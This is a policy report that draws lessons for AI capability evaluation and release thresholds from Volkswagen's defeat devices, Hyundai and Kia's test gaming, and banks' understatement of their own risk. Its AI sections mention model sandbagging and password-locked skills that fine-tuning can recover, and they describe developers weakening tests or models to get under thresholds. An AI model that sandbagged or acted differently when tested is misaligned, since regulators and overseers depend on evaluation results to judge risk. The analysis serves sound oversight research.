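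Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only if it detected a test. They also had the software check the steering wheel angle so that it could tell more reliably when the car was on test rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

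Researchers exposed the scheme by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to show European legislators that the same makers could build cleaner cars under the tougher American limits. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) record in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that their team at West Virginia University received about $69,000 for the work. In spring 2013 the team fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers and drove them on five routes in California. The state regulator's laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers.

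| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route, where it was about 10 times the limit |

The BMW's results were strong evidence that a diesel could stay clean in ordinary driving. But *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned that its conclusions applied only to the three cars tested. Even the Passat stayed below the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on.

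The road tests had revealed the gap but not its cause. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems. The California Air Resources Board ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen admitted the real cause in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the EPA's notice of violation on 18 September, which covered about 482,000 cars.

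A week later, the EPA began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel model on the US market with procedures designed to find defeat devices. According to an agency statement republished by ScienceBlog, the testing led directly to a second notice in November, for cars with larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche engines. Those cars emitted up to nine times the limit. The two notices covered about 590,000 cars, some from the 2009 model year.

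Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. With civil settlements, the US cases cost it about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car, including compensation to owners. Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025) puts the total cost of the scandal at more than $33 billion. Volkswagen had settled an earlier US case over defeat devices for $120,000 in 1974.

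Courts have taken much longer to deal with the people involved. In 2017, a US judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years in prison. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers. According to the broadcaster DW, a former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years. AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025) reports a suspended sentence for Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the Volkswagen brand's former head of development.

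None of those four verdicts is final, because appeals are pending. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that another trial, with six defendants, opened on 24 November 2026 and has hearings scheduled until December 2028. By then, more than 13 years will have passed since the first notice of violation. A manager deciding whether to cheat would have had good reason to give less weight to a personal penalty that distant, even if the company had to pay much sooner.

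### Hyundai and Kia's choice of results

Before a laboratory can test a car on rollers, it needs to know how much resistance the car meets on a real road. The maker measures this with a coastdown test. A driver takes the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and lets it coast while instruments record how quickly it slows. If the maker reports too little resistance, the laboratory sets the rollers' resistance too low, and the engine burns less fuel in the test than it would on the road.

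EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) lists several ways the two companies appear to have lowered that figure. They tested only at temperatures at which their cars coasted farther, and they prepared the tyres to get the best results. In some cases they relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. They also picked favourable results from a large number of runs instead of taking the average.

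A car maker can substantially understate a car's resistance without falsifying any measurement, by reporting only its best test run. Suppose repeated runs of the same car vary randomly around its true resistance, with a standard deviation of 3%. The best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations below the true value, so a maker that reports only that run will understate the resistance by about 5.6%. An AI developer that runs a capability test repeatedly and publishes only the lowest score understates its model's capability in the same way.

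Car owners were the first to question Hyundai's mileage figures. WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty* (2012) reports that the EPA had received complaints about the figures and that its laboratory saw discrepancies. In 2012 the agency ran its own coastdown tests on production cars from many makers, and the Hyundais and Kias met more resistance than the companies had reported. No software was cheating the test, so the EPA could find the problem by repeating the test properly.

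In November 2012 the companies corrected the ratings of roughly 900,000 cars, about 35% of those they had sold in the US from the 2011 to 2013 model years. The EPA's list of corrections shows that most ratings fell by one or two miles per gallon. The worst case was a version of the Kia Soul, whose highway rating dropped from 35 to 29, so it used about 21% more fuel per mile than the label showed.

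The 2014 settlement covered nearly 1.2 million cars. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty, or about $85 per car, which was then the largest under the Clean Air Act. They also agreed to spend about $50 million on better testing and gave up greenhouse-gas credits worth over $200 million, but they hadn't earned those credits. Attorney General Eric Holder pointed out when he announced the settlement that honest makers may spend more to cut emissions and then lose sales to rivals that exaggerate their fuel economy.

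The government did not have to prove that anyone at Hyundai or Kia meant to deceive. It alleged a violation for every car sold that had more road resistance than its certificate application stated. This approach avoids having to distinguish neglect from intent, which is very hard to do for weak AI tests. It works because road resistance is a physical quantity that the government can measure itself.

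Until they corrected their procedures, Hyundai and Kia also had to have a separate team repeat the coastdown tests. The team could not include anyone who had done the original work or have access to the original data. Testers who don't know the reported figure can't adjust their choices to match it. An AI company could have a capability test repeated blind in the same way, although a team inside the company would still know which result its employer wanted.

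EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* also lists corrected ratings for cars from Ford, BMW, Mercedes and the Volkswagen group.

### The European gap between laboratory and road

In Europe, the gap between official and actual fuel use spread across the whole car market. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) compared official carbon dioxide figures, which are proportional to fuel use, with records of everyday driving for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. An earlier edition, ICCT (2016), had estimated the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015.

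New European cars officially emitted about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 and about 120 in 2015, a cut of 50 grams. Adding the gaps between official and real-world emissions from the earlier edition raises those figures to about 185 and 170. Because the gap grew, the real cut was only about 15 grams.

Car makers could achieve much of the reduction in their test figures without breaking the rules. They could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine did not have to charge it, and they could declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. Small allowances like these add up, as they also do in a weak AI test.

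Not all of the gap came from gaming. The journal review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* (2017) confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment strongly affect how much fuel it uses. But these factors explain why there was a gap in 2001 better than why it had more than quadrupled by 2015, since drivers would have had to become far more wasteful in that time. The timing also points to the makers' incentives, because the gap more than doubled in the six years after the EU adopted binding carbon dioxide targets for new cars in 2009.

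Weak enforcement probably made gaming easier. ICCT (2015) found that European authorities didn't retest vehicles before sale, whereas US regulators retested about 15% of vehicles and could demand tests of cars taken from the assembly line. Only some EU countries checked cars in use, and those checks didn't cover carbon dioxide. European makers also chose and paid the firms that supervised their tests, which created a conflict of interest. Researchers have measured the effect of this kind of conflict among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

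An ICCT statement republished in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* says that the gap grew much less in the United States. Stricter checking is a likely reason, but the EPA also adjusts laboratory results downwards for real driving conditions before it prints them on a label.

### Raising the starting point

From 2017 the EU replaced its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, the WLTP. It also planned to set the targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a maker's 2021 emissions, measured on the new test. This gave makers a reason to want high readings, because a higher 2021 figure would make the later targets easier to meet. Until 2020 they still had to meet targets expressed in old-test figures, so a high reading on the new test did little to make compliance harder.

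In July 2018 the European Commission warned that makers could inflate the starting point. Its scientists examined data from the new test for 114 cars and found that declared emissions averaged 4.5% higher than measured ones, and were 13% higher in some cases. They also found signs that makers were raising the measured emissions. Some began the test with a drained battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or switched off the function that stops the engine when the car is stationary.

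Suppose a maker's cars really emit 120 grams per kilometre in 2021, and the law requires a 15% cut by 2025. The target should be 102 grams. If the maker overstates its 2021 emissions by 4.5%, its starting point becomes 125.4 grams and its target 106.6, so a real cut of 11% is enough. With a 13% overstatement, a real cut of 4% would be enough.

The EU responded by calculating the starting point from measured rather than declared emissions and tightening the rules on batteries and engine settings. It could do this in time because the Commission had looked at the data before the starting point became fixed.

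Under a rule like DeepSeek's, a developer would benefit from inflating the reference model's score. A regulator that looked only for suspiciously low scores would miss this.

### Cars built to clear a tax step

Car makers sometimes respond to a threshold by changing the car rather than the test. The US "gas guzzler" tax rises in steps, from nothing for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon to $1,000 for one rated just below that, and up to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. *Car Notches* (2012), by the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod, found more cars just on the favourable side of these steps than a smooth spread of ratings would produce. It found a similar pattern in fuel-economy labels, where rounding can turn a tiny improvement into an extra mile per gallon.

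A maker can move a car into a lower tax band with a small change, for example to its tyres or engine tuning. The improvement may be genuine, but the tax saving is out of proportion to it. At the threshold of 22.5 miles per gallon, a gain of a tenth of a mile per gallon can save $1,000 in tax per car, while a much larger gain within a band saves none.

Moonshot changed the product in this sense when it removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro. A developer facing a fixed release threshold could remove just enough ability to get under it. This would be better than running a weak test, but the change may be less likely to last than more efficient tyres on a car, because attackers have a strong motive to retrain the model to restore the ability.

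Sallee and Slemrod's method also suggests a way to detect gaming by AI developers. If many AI models scored just below a threshold and few just above, regulators would have reason to look more closely, but they would need many comparable results to see such a pattern. Hundreds of car models go through the same test every year, whereas only a few AI models come near a release threshold, and their developers use different tests. A cluster of scores would also not show whether developers had weakened the models or the testing.

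### Who gains when makers game a test?

Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee concluded in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021) that car buyers do not necessarily lose when fuel-economy figures are wrong, even though they pay more for fuel than they expected. They used fuel-card records from Dutch drivers to estimate the gap between official ratings and actual consumption, and found that it grew sharply after European policy became stricter. They then modelled the car market to estimate how this affected buyers.

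Gaming the tests misled some buyers into choosing the wrong car. But it cost makers less than building more efficient cars, and competition led them to pass part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Reynaert and Sallee estimated that buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing the wrong car. People harmed by the extra emissions did not share in that gain.

This makes it harder to rely on customers to object to weak tests. Some Hyundai owners did complain, because they could see what they were spending on fuel. Users of an open-weight AI model have even less reason to object to a weak capability test, since it gets them the model sooner and with fewer restrictions.

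### What on-road testing changed

Portable analysers made it possible to regulate what cars emit in traffic. ICCT (2014) gathered road data on 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 kilometres. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

From September 2017, new European models had to pass a road test before approval. The EU at first allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 it allowed new models 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that diesel cars approved under the road-test rules emitted about three-quarters less NOx than earlier cars certified to the same 80-milligram laboratory limit. The road test was not the only cause, since the Volkswagen scandal had also exposed makers to lawsuits and bad publicity, but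 the rule made them use technology they already had. In the United States, Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment that had been used to catch it.

Progress on carbon dioxide was slower, because the road test set no limit for it. The EU relied on the more realistic laboratory test and on fuel meters, which new cars have had to carry since 2021. The Commission's first analysis of the meter data, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. This was about half the 2017 gap, but much of the improvement came from higher official figures rather than cleaner cars. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, mainly because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

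### Why a model is harder to check than a car

Regulators can define normal driving and measure a car's emissions with an analyser on the exhaust pipe, although the result depends on the route and the driver, as the Jetta's range of 15 to 35 times the limit shows. Testing an AI model is different because testers have to work to bring out its abilities, so a regulator's own test can understate them if too little effort goes into it.

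The nearest equivalent of a fuel meter would be a record of how people actually use a model. A developer can keep one if it runs a closed model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to obtain for testing than cars, because they can be downloaded. The West Virginia team showed how much a small outside project can uncover, but its $69,000 budget would cover only a small part of the kind of attack that OpenAI simulated on gpt-oss.

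Cars are much easier to fix after sale than open models are after release. Volkswagen sold cars with defeat devices in the United States for about seven years, but it could still buy them back or repair them. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists repairs that the agency approved for successive groups of models in 2017 and 2018, and a proposed repair that it rejected for one version of the Passat. The buybacks and repairs couldn't undo past pollution, but they reduced further emissions from those cars. Published weights can't be repaired this way, so an outside check of an open model must happen before release to prevent the harm.

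## What happened when banks' own figures decided which rules applied?

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans and trades are, and those estimates help decide how much capital they must hold. Banks are the closest match to an AI developer grading its own model, because their estimates are judgements about the future, made with methods they largely design themselves. A car maker's emissions figures are easier to verify, since an analyser on the exhaust pipe can check them. Three studies have found that banks' estimates tend to be lower when the bank has more to gain from a low figure.

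### How a lower estimate saves money

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks often prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on each euro of shareholders' money. Regulators set a minimum because the public may have to pay if a large bank fails. Most big financial centres base that minimum on standards from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors.

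For a loan, the basic rule is

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%.

Under the standardised approach, regulators set the risk weight. The Basel II rules of 2007 set a weight of 100% for unsecured loans to companies without a credit rating, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital. Basel II also let banks apply to use internal models instead. A bank using them estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose in a default. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

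A bank can free a lot of capital by slightly lowering its estimate of a borrower's chance of default. Behn, Haselmann and Vig calculate in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021) that a €100 million loan requires about €5.2 million of capital if the bank puts the chance of default at 0.38%, the median in their German data, and €6.1 million if it puts it at 0.54%. The lower estimate frees €0.9 million, which the bank can use to support more lending or pay out to shareholders.

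Regulators had good reasons to let banks use their own figures. The earlier rules put assets into a few broad groups, and a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier assets in a group without needing more capital. Internal models were supposed to require more capital for riskier loans. Supervisors also approved each model, and in Germany a bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. AI developers usually face much less scrutiny before they test their own models.

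### Estimated and actual defaults in Germany

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues, 45 adopted internal models. They moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank's default estimates therefore determined its capital for some of its loans but not others. The researchers could compare both sets of estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012.

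| Average across the 45 banks' loans | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate charged | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks were slightly too cautious when their estimates had no effect on capital, and too optimistic when they did. The gap lasted through both a downturn and a recovery, so an unexpected recession can't explain it.

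Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had loans from more than one of these banks. A company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks should have reached similar figures. But for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that did not.

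Banks understated the risk of default most for the loans that seemed safest, where a lower estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of all the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

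The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported, since they charged more for the loans they had rated as safer. However, competition between banks could explain some of the gap without any intent to mislead. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan. That bank would then hold the loans whose risk its model had underestimated, even if nobody had tried to understate it. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but doubt that it can explain the higher interest rates.

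The researchers don't accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their risk estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Banks underestimated risk more in loans made after the rules changed. They may have done this through the judgement that goes into an estimate, such as a loan officer's view of a company's managers. A bank could leave out unfavourable information without changing the approved model, much as an AI developer could use a respectable set of test questions but put little effort into elicitation.

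Supervisors had trouble seeing the pattern because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not have the loans' interest rates. If a model covered 100 of the apparently safest loans, and defaults were independent with a true rate of 0.53%, there would be no defaults in 59% of years. A supervisor looking only at that model would usually have had no evidence that the true rate was about nine times the model's estimate.

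### Several banks' estimates of the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each makes its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used supervisory records from 2010 to 2013 to compare 15 banks' estimates on 14,870 of these loans. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

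Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. For each percentage point drop in a bank's main capital ratio, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with low and high capital differed by as much as one percentage point. Lowering an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts a typical loan's risk weight from about 90% to 75%, which reduces the required capital by a sixth.

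To test whether banks with little capital were more relaxed about risk and sincerely believed their lower estimates, Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time. They found that a bank's estimates were lower in periods when it had less capital. The effect was weaker for companies with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders have more information. The estimates of banks short of capital also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that those banks set rates using information they had left out of their estimates.

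The evidence has limits. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet set their official capital, although they already had a reason to develop models that would give favourable results later. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013), an earlier study of nine large US banks, also found that default estimates for shared loans varied widely, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement between banks may therefore be honest, and the same would probably be true of disagreement between AI testers.

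### Trading losses and the traffic-light check

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is $50 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is called an exception.

Since 1996, the Basel rules have set capital for trading by multiplying ten-day value-at-risk by at least three. To discourage banks from underreporting risk, supervisors count each bank's exceptions over the past year and put the bank in one of three zones.

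| Zone | Exceptions in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | The multiplier stays at 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | The multiplier rises with each exception, and the bank must show that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | The multiplier is 4, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using its model |

The check is good at finding large errors. Over 250 trading days, an honest bank with an accurate model expects 2.5 exceptions and has about an 11% chance of getting five or more through bad luck. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports 20% too little risk expects about eight exceptions and has only about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone.

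The penalty is weaker. If the true value-at-risk is $100 million, an honest bank in the green zone needs $300 million of capital. A bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million until the exceptions build up. With the highest multiplier it needs $320 million, just $20 million more than the honest bank. If it understates its risk by a fraction u, the highest multiplier takes away the whole saving only when

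4 × (1 − u) ≥ 3,

which means when u is 25% or less. A bank that reported a third too little risk would still need only about $267 million in the red zone, unless the supervisor stopped it from using its model.

Understating risk also appeals to a bank short of capital because the bank saves capital immediately and pays later, when it may be able to raise money more cheaply. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for such understatement at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank for one quarter.

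The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate 99% estimates should produce. But the rate was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, when the banks seem to have been cautious, and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

Falling markets can cause exceptions at every bank, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was lower by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, that means the bank understated its risk by about 20%. The link between lower capital and more exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

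The researchers also compared banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. A green bank has more to lose from another exception than a bank already heading for yellow, because crossing the line brings extra scrutiny. Banks just over the line averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those in the green group. This fits the incentive, but the yellow group had only 24 observations, and some of those banks may simply have had worse models.

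Some banks apparently understated their risk even though they had strong reasons to expect that the check would catch them. This is a reason to doubt that the prospect of later exposure will keep AI developers honest. Regulators have also considered letting banks pledge a loss limit in advance and penalising them for exceeding it.

### A floor under the banks' own figures

The output floor limits how much a bank can save with internal models. The bank adds up its assets after applying the risk weights, once with its models and once with the regulators' standard weights. When the rule is fully in force, the total it uses for its capital requirement must be at least 72.5% of the standard total:

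total used = the larger of (own total) and (72.5% × standard total).

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the Basel Committee's example of a bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets as 76 with its own models and 140 with the standard method. The bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, which is 101.5. At 8% of risk-weighted assets, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still less than the 11.2 it would need without its own models.

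The floor works without anyone having to prove that an estimate is wrong. Once a bank has reached it, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But a bank above the floor can still gain by understating its risk. If its honest total were 130, it could understate its risk by 22% before the floor had any effect.

The floor also penalises some honest banks. If the bank in the example does have unusually safe loans, 76 may be the right figure, and the floor makes it hold capital for risks it doesn't have. A bank at the floor also has less reason to prefer a safe borrower to a risky one with the same standard weight, which is the problem internal models were meant to solve.

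Supervisors can instead correct the models themselves. The European Central Bank tried this between 2016 and 2021, in a review that produced more than 5,000 findings. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the review added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of about 12% for the models it covered. They argue that large unexplained differences between banks remained and that the output floor is still necessary. A deputy head of the French banking supervisor disagrees. Alexander (2026) reports in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* that the official believes this review and other model repairs have already dealt with the problem.

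It is too early to tell which of them is right, because the floor is still low. The EU set it at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example has a floor of 77, barely above its own figure of 76. Concessions for some loans will last until the end of 2032 and could be extended by four years. Walker (2025) reports in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the complete rule would raise large EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033.

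Some officials want to weaken the floor before then. France's supervisor has asked the EU to make permanent changes, which Finnish and Dutch supervisors have resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that, of the options under discussion, making the temporary concessions permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. The European Banking Authority planned to advise on future revisions before the end of 2026 (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

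The United Kingdom will introduce its version in January 2027 and phase in the floor until 2030, according to the accounting firm KPMG. In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed to stop the largest banks from using internal models to calculate the capital they need against loans, which would remove most of the reason for a floor. Banks could still use models for trading, but Arnal and Lannoo point out that the standard calculation there could in some cases act as a ceiling on required capital instead of a floor.

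The system that includes the traffic-light check is also changing. The EU has delayed its new capital requirements for trading until January 2027, so its banks still used the older methods during 2026. UK banks can keep their existing trading models until January 2028, according to Eurofi (2026), a European financial think tank.

### Shrinking at the end of the year

Some banks lower the figures they report by briefly changing what they own. Regulators score the largest international banks on how much damage their failure would do, using size, trading activity and other measures. A higher score can move a bank into a group that must hold more capital. In its 2025 assessment, the Basel Committee still calculated the scores from figures for the end of the financial year.

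Banks therefore have a reason to be smaller on that date. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Basel Committee found sizeable adjustments around the year-end, especially in derivatives. The committee attributed about half of the contraction it observed at these banks to this practice, known as window dressing. *Basel III Endgame*, an account of the US proposals by the consultancy Onepoint, cites research showing that banks close to a threshold cut certain short-term loans in the last four days of the year.

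These banks may be reporting accurately, because they are smaller on 31 December. But they can grow again in January, so the figure misrepresents their size during the rest of the year. Averaging would help, while a better audit of the year-end accounts wouldn't. If a bank shrinks by 25% for the last four days of the year, its year-end figure falls by 25%, but its daily average for the year falls by only about 0.3%. An average of twelve month-end figures would fall by about 2%, and the bank could lower it further by shrinking at the end of every month.

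The US proposal of March 2026 would replace the year-end snapshot with daily or monthly averages, according to Onepoint. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* reports that similar changes the Basel Committee proposed could steady short-term lending at year-end but reduce how much business the banks can take on.

Averaging would make little sense for an AI release, because an attacker can use a model's best performance. The closest AI equivalent to a bank that grows again in January is a model that regains a dangerous ability when someone retrains it.

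### Staying below $75 million

Some US companies stayed small for years to avoid a rule on financial controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, requires companies to assess their own financial controls and larger companies to have an outside auditor check that assessment. The threshold is a public float of $75 million, which is the market value of the shares held by investors who don't control the company. Between 2003 and 2008, regulators repeatedly postponed the requirements for companies below that threshold.

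Crossing the threshold raises a company's compliance costs. In a sample of 96 companies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that these costs were 19% higher for companies without an exemption than for those with one, but it warned that the sample does not represent all companies.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies had an incentive to stay below the exemption threshold and acted on it. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, and released more bad news, which can hold down the share price.

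The first three are real changes, so a regulator that measured these companies' floats perfectly would still have found them below $75 million. Releasing more bad news is harder to classify, because the news may be true and the company may only be publishing what it would otherwise have kept quiet. Companies can also borrow instead of issuing shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) warns that such choices probably have downsides, because smaller companies are already more likely to have a lot of debt and to risk bankruptcy.

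A release threshold for AI models is more like the $75 million line than the rules for bank loans. A bank can hold a little less capital each time it lowers its estimates, however high or low they were to begin with, but an AI developer gains nothing from a lower score until the score falls below the threshold. At that point, the developer avoids all the extra conditions at once.

Stricter testing would stop a developer from pretending its model is weaker than it is, but not from actually weakening the model to get under the threshold, just as these companies did stay small.

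### Too few catastrophes to check against

The bank studies were possible because banks' forecasts can be compared with outcomes so often. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 yearly observations of loans under internal models, and a trading desk tests its forecast about 250 times a year. Nobody can check an AI developer's forecast of catastrophic misuse this way, because such events are extremely rare and even one would be unacceptable.

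Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that an AI model is safe. Suppose a safe model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, a dangerous one has a 1% chance, and a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a given model is dangerous. After ten years without a catastrophe, the regulator should still think the chance is about 28%. In Germany, the worst understatement of risk was for the loans with the fewest expected defaults, where a supervisor checking one risk model also had the least evidence. This lack of evidence is much more extreme for catastrophic misuse of AI.

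Capability tests can be checked more often. If an outsider later gets a much higher score from the same weights, the result is a little like an exception in the traffic-light system. But it shows only that the first test missed an ability, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. The higher score also comes after the release, whereas a supervisor that finds a bank's estimates too low can order the bank to raise more capital before the losses occur.

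An output floor doesn't require waiting for losses, so it may transfer better to AI. But the banking version relies on standard risk weights that regulators had already written. An AI version would need a standard test that developers could not weaken, and regulators would have to keep improving it as people found better ways to bring out what models can do.

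## Can a rule say how hard a developer must try?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already promise a level of testing effort, but a developer and a regulator could interpret the wording very differently. A rule could specify more exactly which version to test, how much to spend and when the tester may stop. It would still need to allow for what a good test misses.

### What Appendix 3.2 requires

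*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories, in Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter, to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Examples include more computing time, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its rivals test the same way.

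The appendix also sets two minimum standards. The tester must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its own risk scenarios, and it must use tools and scaffolding that match what people are likely to use with the model. The developer of an open-weight model can rule out few tools or scaffolds, because anyone can connect the model to any of them.

Under Appendix 3.4, testers need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to fix software errors and refusals that would artificially lower the score. The appendix gives twenty business days as an appropriate length for most tests, but it gives no figure for computing power or staff.

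A determined developer could still justify a weak test. Fine-tuning is only an example of a suitable technique, and the developer writes the risk scenarios. If its scenario assumes the attacker cannot fine-tune, as Meta assumed for its Code World Model, the developer can match that attacker without fine-tuning. The AI Office can challenge the scenario, and it gets more evidence than the public. Each signatory must report how it elicited the model's capabilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, with more on request.

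### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which have all published open-weight models, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI or Thinking Machines. Appendix 3.2 therefore does not bind most of the developers whose open-weight models appear in this account.

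Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act if it covers their models, but they have to show their compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gives developers some reason to sign, but one that expects to struggle with Appendix 3.2 may prefer to make its own case for compliance.

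### Ways to specify effort

A rule that lists required methods is the easiest kind to write and check. The online guide *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends web browsing and code execution, many attempts where the threat allows them, and a search of the transcripts for trivial failures. But a developer could use every method on the list badly, for example by fine-tuning for an hour on a handful of examples. Further training on similar tasks, which the guide treats as a bonus, should be compulsory for an open-weight model, since fine-tuning worked best at recovering password-locked skills in *The Elicitation Game* (2025).

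A minimum budget would stop a developer from using each method only briefly. Choosing that budget is difficult because hard tasks need far more computing than easy ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. As a rough guide, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A rule that gave every task the same budget would therefore cut off the hardest tasks first, and those may matter most for a danger threshold.

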